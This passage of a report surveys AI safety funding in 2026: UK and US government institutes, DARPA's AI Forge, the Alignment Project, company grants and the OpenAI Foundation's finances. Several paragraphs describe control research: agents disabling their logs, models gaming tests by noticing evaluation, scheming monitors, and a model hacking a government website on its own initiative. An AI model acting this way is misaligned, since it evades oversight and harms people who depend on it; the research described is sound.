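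The Challenge Fund's application process, set out in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, is quick for a government. Applicants first send a short expression of interest. Those who pass work on a full proposal with a member of the institute's staff, and most should have a decision eight to ten weeks after first applying. Payment is slower, because the institute pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a few weeks of salaries while it waits, but a new charity with no reserves may struggle to, and would be better off with one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's quick grants.

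Private money has also made it harder for the institute to keep its staff. Geoffrey Irving and others from its alignment team left to found Resolution, whose $160 million grant roughly equals two years of the institute's whole budget under the 2025 plan.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks, fraud and weapons development. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, according to Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

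Work on loss of human control continued after the change. The institute still lists alignment and control among its research areas, and five months after changing its name it launched its largest grant programme, which is devoted to alignment. The new remit makes it easier to justify work that ministers can present as protecting the country, such as research on keeping AI systems under human control. Research on systems that treat job applicants unfairly does not fit that description, so the people doing it now have to look elsewhere for money.

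### The US centre

The US government set up its own AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". But its duties stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It still tests models for dangerous capabilities, writes security guidance and works with companies on voluntary standards.

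The office has since changed its name again. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By October the office was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The centre's funding stayed the same after its name changed. It received $10 million for the 2026 financial year, as it had in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress had not guaranteed the centre that amount. It told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" could go through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

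A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years, brings the US centre's 2026 total to about $15 million. Transformer calculated that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The US centre has strong technical people, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the government struggles to recruit testers because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

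Members of both parties want to give the centre more money. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to establish it in law with $20 million a year, and a House committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year, but he could not get that into the bill, partly because a House rule caps what a bill can authorise for an agency. In November House Republicans were trying to pass a broader AI bill that would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Even if that bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money in separate legislation, because an authorisation only permits spending.

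Lack of influence has been at least as serious a problem as lack of money. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. His replacement left within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. The centre tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted their export, but its findings appear to have had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest between presidential advisers and business leaders.

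The centre had not resumed publishing by November, and the head of NIST was standing in as its director, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. The White House was also planning to bring three of the centre's senior officials under its direct supervision, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A larger budget would help the centre hire, but researchers elsewhere would learn little from its tests unless it could publish the results.

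Canada's effort is closer in size to the American one. Its government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. Part of that money pays for outside research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds university scientists.

### AI Forge

Two other US agencies plan to pay universities for research that overlaps with AI safety. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot military technology, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic science, designed a programme called AI Forge with help from the centre at NIST. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists three subjects: interpretability (making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people), control (keeping that behaviour within set limits) and adversarial robustness (making systems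 withstand deliberate attack).

The case for public money is that companies will not pay for this work. Military systems have to operate where mistakes kill people, act faster than a person can supervise, and keep classified information compartmentalised. The programme's research agenda describes these problems as underfunded because solving them brings no immediate profit. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies met to agree on what researchers should study. They settled on 15 challenges, which the agencies will revise every six months.

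Some of the challenges could have come from an alignment group. One concerns sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can reach. Under the agenda, designers should assume that the agent may not be trustworthy, perhaps because its goals have drifted from those of its operators. Approving every action in advance would be too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions, monitoring the others while the agent works, and auditing samples. Another challenge is to build tests that a model cannot game by noticing that it is being tested.

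Elsewhere the military purpose is plainer. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning after they enter service, which an enemy could corrupt with false data. According to the agenda, the benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, and the researchers' task is to make them secure. A scientist who thought the armed forces should not use them at all would have trouble arguing that in a proposal. The programme's stated aims include preserving American dominance in AI, whereas some of the projects Tallinn supports would slow AI development.

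The same findings could still be useful in both military and commercial systems. For example, both would benefit from a reliable way to detect that an agent is departing from its instructions. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, which shared the programme's call with alignment researchers, describes the programme's work as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

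Little funding can be traced so far. In October 2026 a Department of War press release, republished as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, listed AI Forge at $40 million among projects the department might pursue with the NSF. That sum is at most a commitment, and the release does not specify how many years it covers or how the agencies would split the cost. Universities sent nearly 130 responses to a request for information in June, but those described what the universities could do and were not grant applications.

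A forum of universities, companies and government officials, run by a nonprofit, is supposed to choose and manage the projects. Member companies that had already helped write the research questions would therefore also have a say in who is paid to answer them. DARPA had planned to launch the forum in summer 2026, but in October its website still said that it would establish one. According to the website, AI companies that join could improve their standing with national security agencies, help shape how the government verifies AI systems, and draw on leading university researchers.

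### How the Alignment Project works

The UK institute's Alignment Project is the clearest example of a government raising money for alignment from other funders. It is a pooled fund, launched on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 it had grown to over £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, as the government announced in UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*:

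£5.6 million ÷ £27 million = 21%

OpenAI's contribution also made up nearly half of the growth since the launch. Microsoft joined at the same time, but the announcement did not include the amount it contributed. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists a mixed group of sixteen backers, including the institute itself.

| Kind of backer | Names |
|---|---|
| Government safety institutes | UK, Canada, Australia |
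| Research funders | UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, CIFAR |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures |

The list makes the British government's part look smaller than it is, since UK Research and Innovation and ARIA get their budgets from the same department as the institute. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out that only OpenAI's individual contribution is public, so it is impossible to work out what share of the £27 million comes from taxpayers. The companies that contribute also run their own grant programmes.

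The Alignment Project's first round supported just over 60 projects in eight countries, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum. A grant of that size can pay a small team for a year or more, unlike the Long-Term Future Fund's typical $25,000. Researchers can also get cloud computing, advice from the institute's alignment team and, if their work has commercial prospects, investment from the private backers.

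The February announcement described the grants as awarded, which does not necessarily mean the money has been paid. If the project pays in arrears, as the Challenge Fund does, much of the £27 million will reach laboratories well after 2026.

Applicants had to address one of two questions from the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they may attempt to. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software, and the agent could switch off the logs that record what it does. Work on the first question might produce another system that detects the attempt and blocks it. Work on the second would change how the company trains the agent so that it does not try to switch off the logs.

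Monitoring AI agents and training them better fail in different ways, which is a reason to fund both. A monitor is only useful if the agent cannot fool it, and that gets harder to guarantee as agents become more capable. Better training would remove the need for a monitor, but nobody can yet verify that it has worked, because a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. Work on monitoring is close to what Redwood Research calls AI control, while work on training is alignment in the narrower sense.

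The institute broke each question down by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most experimental, hoping to attract people from outside AI. The project's advisory board also includes people from other fields. Shafi Goldwasser helped invent interactive proofs, which let someone with little computing power check the claims of someone with far more. Alignment researchers want a similar method for people who have to check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. Marcelo Mattar studies psychology and neuroscience. The other members are Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Andrea Lincoln, Sydney Levine and Buck Shlegeris.

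Several board members have ties to organisations with an interest in the outcome. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which depends on Coefficient Giving. The field is so small that a board without such ties would probably know less about it. The UK government described the board as leading the project, but did not say who makes the final choice or whether funders can object to a grant. Those rules would show whether providing a fifth of the money gives OpenAI any influence over which research goes ahead.

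A second round has not happened. The government promised in February that one would open in the summer, and in March the project's website still listed summer as the expected time for applications to reopen. By August the website said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Researchers who had held back applications for the summer lost at least half a year. Irving and several colleagues had left for Resolution in the meantime. They were part of the team that ran the first round, so their departure could easily have delayed the second, but the institute has not confirmed any connection.

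### What ministers want from safety research

British ministers justify the institute largely by AI's potential benefits to the economy. In its announcement, HM Treasury argues that Britain will get these benefits only if public services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a lack of trust was among the biggest barriers to people using AI. These are good reasons to fund research that finds and fixes faults, but weaker reasons to fund research that might conclude that companies should wait before building something. A minister who hopes to attract those companies to Britain may not welcome that conclusion.

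Industry supports the spending too. techUK, whose members include technology companies, had asked for a larger budget for the institute before Healey announced one. Companies gain when a respected public body tests their products, because taxpayers cover most of the cost and customers may trust the results more than a company's own assurances.

In Washington, the two aims now openly conflict. Some members of Congress think the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could work against safety, and have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. A move would change which interests the centre has to satisfy. Under the Department of War, for instance, it would probably do more work on weapons and cyber-attacks and less on harms to consumers.

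Security priorities also affect which risks get money. Britain's October package included £165 million to protect against biological threats, more than it gave the institute, and most of the rest went to cyber defence. Biological and cyber threats are easier to explain to voters than the possibility that a future AI system will pursue its own goals. The incidents of 2026 may have made that possibility easier to explain, since a model's hacking a government website on its own initiative is both a security breach and a failure of control.

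### Dependence on companies and on elections

Both governments rely on AI companies for access to unreleased models. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Nothing suggests this has happened, and the vulnerabilities OpenAI and Anthropic have published indicate that they find the testing useful. But the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with these companies that a regulator with legal powers would not have.

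OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their connection with the British government by helping to pay for the Alignment Project and promising the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government is providing the lab with £100 million in cash. Comparing the two amounts overstates the companies' contribution, since credits cost them less to supply than their face value, but the lab will still depend on the companies for tools it would struggle to replace.

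Trump's order of 2 June 2026 allows, but does not require, developers to give the US government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A bill that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in November would require developers to submit such models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency could extend the review by another 30 days, and developers generally could not release a model until they had acted on the agency's recommendations. Government testers would then no longer depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, but the bill would give the power to an intelligence agency rather than to the centre that does the testing now.

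Elections can change any of these arrangements. The UK institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, and its budget has since both fallen and risen under Labour. It is a directorate of a government department, so a future minister could shrink it or merge it into another body without Parliament having to repeal a law. The next general election is due by August 2029, and the winner will be able to revise the last year of the spending plan.

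In the United States, the presidency has mattered more than Congress. Trump's officials kept the centre but changed its name twice, removed a director and stopped its publications, all without new legislation. Obernolte therefore wants to put the centre into law. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported that he told a hearing in January 2026 it was unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency".

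Trump's party is about to lose control of the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 of its 435 seats in November, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said in the summer that she would have supported giving the centre $100 million a year, so its chances of getting money may improve. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but Trump would have to sign it. He could also go on controlling the centre much as he does now unless the law protected the director's job and the right to publish.

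## Grants from AI companies to outside researchers

AI companies pay their own staff to work on safety, give grants to researchers elsewhere, and donate to groups that campaign on AI policy. The in-house work almost certainly costs the most, but no leading company publishes a budget for it. Grants to outsiders are much smaller. The three best-known programmes each had about $10 million to give, part of it from other funders. Anthropic, by comparison, gave $40 million to one policy group in 2026.

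### In-house safety research

Anthropic had to detail its finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, but its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

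For scale, Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure alone cost $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. There is no public count of how many work on safety.

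The best available measure is based on computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing it used for AI research went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it had counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also warned that the share is a poor guide to total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model. Anthropic produced the figures itself but plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

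Turning the 6% into dollars requires a guess, because Anthropic also uses its computers to serve customers and the 6% applies only to research. Suppose research took a fifth of the computing bill in the first half of 2026, and the July week was typical:

$8.95 billion × 20% × 6% = $107 million

If research accounted for only 2% of the bill, it would still cost about $11 million over six months, not counting salaries. Each of the three best-known grant programmes had roughly that much to give in total.

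How much a company spends on safety depends on what counts as safety, so a published budget would not settle the question. Training a model to follow instructions, or to refuse requests for help with weapons, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Some safety costs would not appear in a research budget. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed in its public filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

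OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish neither a safety budget nor a comparable share of computing.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund had a little over $10 million. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the Packard and McGovern foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn as other backers, but does not break the total down by donor. OpenAI's nonprofit paid the fund $1 million in 2024, according to tax data reported by the news site Observer.

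Much of the money went to testing what malicious users could do with AI models. The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio developed to help show whether leading models could enable dangerous work with viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* calls this a critical question for developers and regulators.

In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named 11 more recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. They shared more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is building monitors meant to detect when an AI agent is "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals its operators don't share. The monitors are "black box", meaning they work without access to the model's internal calculations. The California Institute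 of Technology is working on ways to detect biological threats that mimic natural proteins, and the University of Toronto is studying how penalties might regulate groups of AI agents.

The last call for proposals had closed in January 2025, nearly eleven months before the announcement, though some recipients may have received their money sooner. The Frontier Model Forum had chosen an independent body, the Meridian Institute, to run the fund, but the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which is the companies' own industry body, then took over and now manages the grants.

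The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. It announced no new recipients in the first ten months of 2026, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* concludes that the fund is winding down.

### Superalignment Fast Grants

In 2023, OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt. It took its name from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had set up to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The programme offered $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, nonprofits and individuals, and promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half for living expenses and half for computing and other research costs.

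One suggested subject was "weak-to-strong generalization". A person supervising a far more capable system will sometimes give it mistaken feedback, and researchers want to know whether the system will learn what the person meant or copy the mistakes. Another was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems. For example, an AI assistant that points out suspicious passages might let someone review a million lines of code that they could not review alone.

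The conditions were light. OpenAI told applicants that recipients would have to send a short email every quarter and make their results public at the end. It also invited recipients to a chat group with its own researchers. It hoped to pay students' computing money directly to them, so that their universities would not control how they spent it.

OpenAI's grant programme accepted fewer than 2% of applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). That shows heavy demand, but not how many good proposals went unfunded, because OpenAI had encouraged people with no alignment experience to apply. With grants of $100,000 or more each, the programme could have made at most 100.

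Public records show only part of where the money went. OpenAI's nonprofit paid the University of California, Berkeley $950,000 for superalignment research in 2024. Its giving for all purposes that year was about $7.6 million, so it cannot have paid out the full $10 million in 2024.

### The 2026 calls

In June 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI agents interact. Most safety tests examine one model at a time, so they may miss things that agents do as a group, such as setting off a sudden burst of trading that none of their owners intended. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) asks for realistic test environments such as simulated marketplaces, studies of how networks of agents fail, stress tests of the systems agents use to establish identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents already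 in use.

The call offers smaller awards of up to $300,000 and larger ones of up to $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The $10 million would cover 10 projects at the higher limit or 33 at the lower one. Google DeepMind has not published its share. The other partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google's charitable arm Google.org and the British government's research agency ARIA, so some of the money may come from taxpayers. The call is one of the three from Schmidt Sciences that had no announced winners at the start of November.

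Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data made by human experts, committed $5 million to safety research in September. The money can cover researchers' time, conference costs, access to AI models and the time of experts on Mercor's platform, so part of a grant may pay for Mercor's own service. Applicants must be based in the United States or Britain, and Mercor pays their institution. Small companies may apply unless they compete with Mercor by selling AI training data.

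### Fellowships

Companies also pay individuals to work on safety for a few months without hiring them. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing power, advice from OpenAI staff and, if they want one, a desk in Berkeley. They must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a test for AI models. They get credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

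Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and covers similar subjects, including AI control and the study of models' internal workings. Over 80% of the first group published research and more than 40% joined Anthropic full-time, according to the grants directory Granted AI. If those figures are right, the programme is partly a way of hiring. It trains people who might not otherwise have entered the field, but many then stop being outside researchers.

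### Computing, credits and model access

Much company support comes in kind, usually as credits that researchers spend on requests to the company's AI models or on use of its computers. Credits help because experiments on large models can cost more than a university group can afford. But they cannot pay salaries, so a team needs cash from someone else before it can use them.

Companies usually value credits, such as those promised to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, at the price a customer would pay, which is more than they cost to supply. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs, including training new models, were 55% of its revenue. On that average, $50,000 of credits would cost Anthropic less than $27,500 in computing. The saving disappears if the company is short of computing capacity, because every request from a researcher then displaces one from a paying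 customer.

Some announcements give a single total for cash and in-kind support. OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research* describes a 2025 programme for universities, not specific to safety, whose $50 million covered research grants, computing and model access. It is impossible to tell from that total how many researchers the programme would employ.

Nvidia made by far the largest pledge of support in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker promised British researchers computing "valued at $250 million" over five years, or $50 million a year. That is more than half of the UK AI Security Institute's budget for 2025/26. The valuation is Nvidia's own. If each year's $50 million buys computing at that year's prices, researchers will get more of it as prices fall. If Nvidia has instead fixed the amount of computing at 2026 prices, the later years will cost it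 less than the announcement suggests.

Researchers will use the computers through British cloud companies in Nvidia's partner network, so the gift also brings business to firms that rent out Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says most of the computing is for the wider safety and security community. The rest goes to Imperial College London and two university-led laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. BOLD wants to help AI systems learn and adapt alongside people, while SOFAIR explores new designs for open-source AI. Nvidia has reserved the computing for work on the safety and security of AI agents, but such work at laboratories like these could easily make AI more capable too.

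Smaller offers tie researchers more closely to one company. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 of credits, which expire after a year and work only on OpenAI's models, according to Granted AI. A researcher with no other budget will study those models, even if a rival's would suit the question better. Comparing several companies' models requires credits from each. The company can also retire a model during a project, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

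OpenAI stated this preference explicitly in a grant programme on AI and teenage development, telling applicants that it might favour research involving ChatGPT and would consider how well a project complemented its internal research. It also asked for trustworthy findings, whether or not they were favourable to AI companies. ChatGPT is worth studying because a great many teenagers use it. But readers would learn less about other chatbots, and OpenAI would get evidence about its own product that it might otherwise have had to pay staff to collect.

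Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce this dependence. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 of credits for safety research on such models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Researchers can spend the credits only on Tinker, the company's service for training models further, but others can check the findings on the same model elsewhere. The application needed little more than a one-page summary and CVs, and the company promised to review proposals within a week of the deadline (*Safety Research Grants*).

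### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic's largest known cash gifts for AI safety in 2026 went to advocacy. It gave $20 million in both February and July to Public First Action, a group that Republican and Democratic strategists founded to campaign for AI safeguards. The table compares this $40 million with the cash that companies have announced for outside safety research since 2023, excluding fellowships and in-kind support.

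| Research programme | Announced sum | Other funders included in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | over $10 million | Two foundations, Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | Eric Schmidt |
| Multi-agent call | up to $10 million | Schmidt Sciences, Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA |
| Mercor's fund | $5 million | None named |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | None |

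The research money totals about $43 million over three years, including some from philanthropists and possibly from taxpayers. Anthropic gave nearly as much to one policy group in just over five months.

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a kind of US nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some election work. Anthropic set stricter limits on its two gifts to the group. When it announced the second, Anthropic (2026) explained that both were only for public education and policy work, and that the group may not use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The group can still spend the money on lobbying for a bill or on advertisements about AI policy.

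Like many restrictions on earmarked gifts, Anthropic's condition does not stop the recipient from moving other donors' money to the excluded purpose. Suppose a group has $10 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If a new donor gives it $20 million for education only, it can spend all of the original $10 million on elections without breaking any promise. There is no evidence that Public First Action did this.

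In February Anthropic (2026) listed the policies it wanted the group to support, including transparency rules for the developers of the most powerful models, limits on exports of AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group also opposes federal laws that would override state rules without putting stronger safeguards in their place. Anthropic denied that these policies were for its own benefit and argued that they would bring it more scrutiny. The transparency rules would do so, since they would apply to Anthropic and spare smaller firms, but export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. In July Anthropic also called for action against distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Such action would protect Anthropic's products.

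OpenAI pays policy groups too, but for research. In August 2026 it awarded grants to study AI's economic and social effects to think tanks including the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. Recipients could ask for money, credits or both, for projects generally lasting 6 to 12 months, according to OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants*. Anthropic has made a much larger commitment, mentioning $200 million in its prospectus for studying AI's effects on economies and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is far more than the cash any AI company has announced for outside research on alignment.

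### Why companies pay, and why programmes end

Some of this research is directly useful to the companies. Every developer of a powerful model needs to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they could all use the same good test. Each would prefer that a competitor paid for it, so they have a reason to share the cost through something like the AI Safety Fund. Multi-agent research is also useful to Google, because customers will hesitate to let AI agents trade or negotiate for them if the agents behave unpredictably in groups.

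Companies sometimes pay for research with no obvious commercial use. When OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, it said it wanted to support research that would matter even if today's dominant methods stopped working, and that its gift would not influence which projects were chosen, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That promise is easier to believe than it would be for an in-house programme, because the Alignment Project already had its own selection process.

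Grants are also cheap publicity. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so a $10 million programme would have cost about 0.06% of its revenue for that period. Nvidia's pledge won public praise from two British ministers. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that Britain has no major AI developer and wants a leading role in managing the technology's risks. A chipmaker that helps with that can expect some goodwill when the government buys computers or writes rules.

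The prospect of regulation gives companies another reason to fund outside research. The AI Safety Fund is partly meant to make standardised outside testing possible. If governments later require such tests, companies that helped pay for them will know how they work and may have less to change. Companies can also cite voluntary grants to argue that laws are unnecessary, though Anthropic's largest gifts have gone toward arguing for laws.

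A large company can easily afford grants this small, so cost rarely explains why a programme ends. Changes inside the company matter more. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, months after launching the grants that carried its name. The graduate fellowship was initially for one year, with only a hope of continuing. The AI Safety Fund began to wind down after two rounds, even though its founders' revenues were growing quickly. A company has to honour the grants it has signed but has no duty to offer more, and a researcher who has built a team around one programme may have no similar programme to apply to next.

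A stock market listing could add pressure from shareholders. Anthropic's founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could keep paying for safety work that investors disliked. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used its prospectus to play down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

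## The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is far wealthier than any other funder of AI safety. At the end of 2025 its OpenAI shares were worth about $140 billion, nearly seven times the combined fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Good Ventures. It has committed $25 billion to disease research and to what it calls AI resilience, which includes AI safety. But outsiders can trace very little of its spending to AI safety so far. In June 2026 the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of the recipients.

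### How a nonprofit came to own a quarter of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money from investors. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and profits above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit then did much less itself. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

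OpenAI later considered new structures, some of which would have weakened or ended the nonprofit's control, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. State attorneys general oversee charities' assets, so OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. It completed the restructuring in October 2025.

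The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company that must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion.

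The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That increase would make the company worth about $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. The warrant partly replaces the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps, since both would be valuable only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful.

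The Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI Group, but it alone holds special voting rights that let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices throughout the company.

The stake has since grown in value. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. New investors' shares reduce everyone else's percentage. If the $852 billion includes the new money, and the Foundation neither bought nor sold shares, its stake was worth:

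26% × ($852 billion − $122 billion) = $190 billion

That would be about 22% of the company. If the valuation excludes the new money, the stake was worth about $222 billion.

### Why the stake is not a budget

The Foundation is unlikely to get much cash from dividends soon, because OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion. To fund grants, the Foundation therefore has to sell shares, borrow against them or get cash from someone else, such as the company.

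At the March valuation, the Foundation could cover $1 billion of grants by selling about 0.5% of its stake, and the full $25 billion by selling about 13%. It could sell to private investors, or to the public if OpenAI lists on the stock market, though a lock-up would probably delay those public sales. The Foundation would give up any later growth in the value of the shares it sold, and because it controls OpenAI, a large sale could alarm other investors. Selling might not weaken that control, however, because OpenAI's description of the special voting rights does not mention a minimum shareholding.

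Borrowing would let the Foundation keep its shares, but it would owe interest. If the share price fell sharply, the lender could demand early repayment or more shares as security.

The warrant cannot yet pay for grants. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025. If those rights are the warrant, they will produce no shares until 2040, and then only if the share price has risen enough.

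The law does not set a pace for the Foundation's giving either. In the United States, a private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. For the Foundation that would be:

5% × $140.2 billion = $7 billion a year

But Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that despite its new name, the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, so this rule does not apply to it. Private foundations also generally cannot hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares, including shares held by their insiders. If the Foundation lost its public charity status, it would probably have to sell part of its stake and give away several times what it now plans to.

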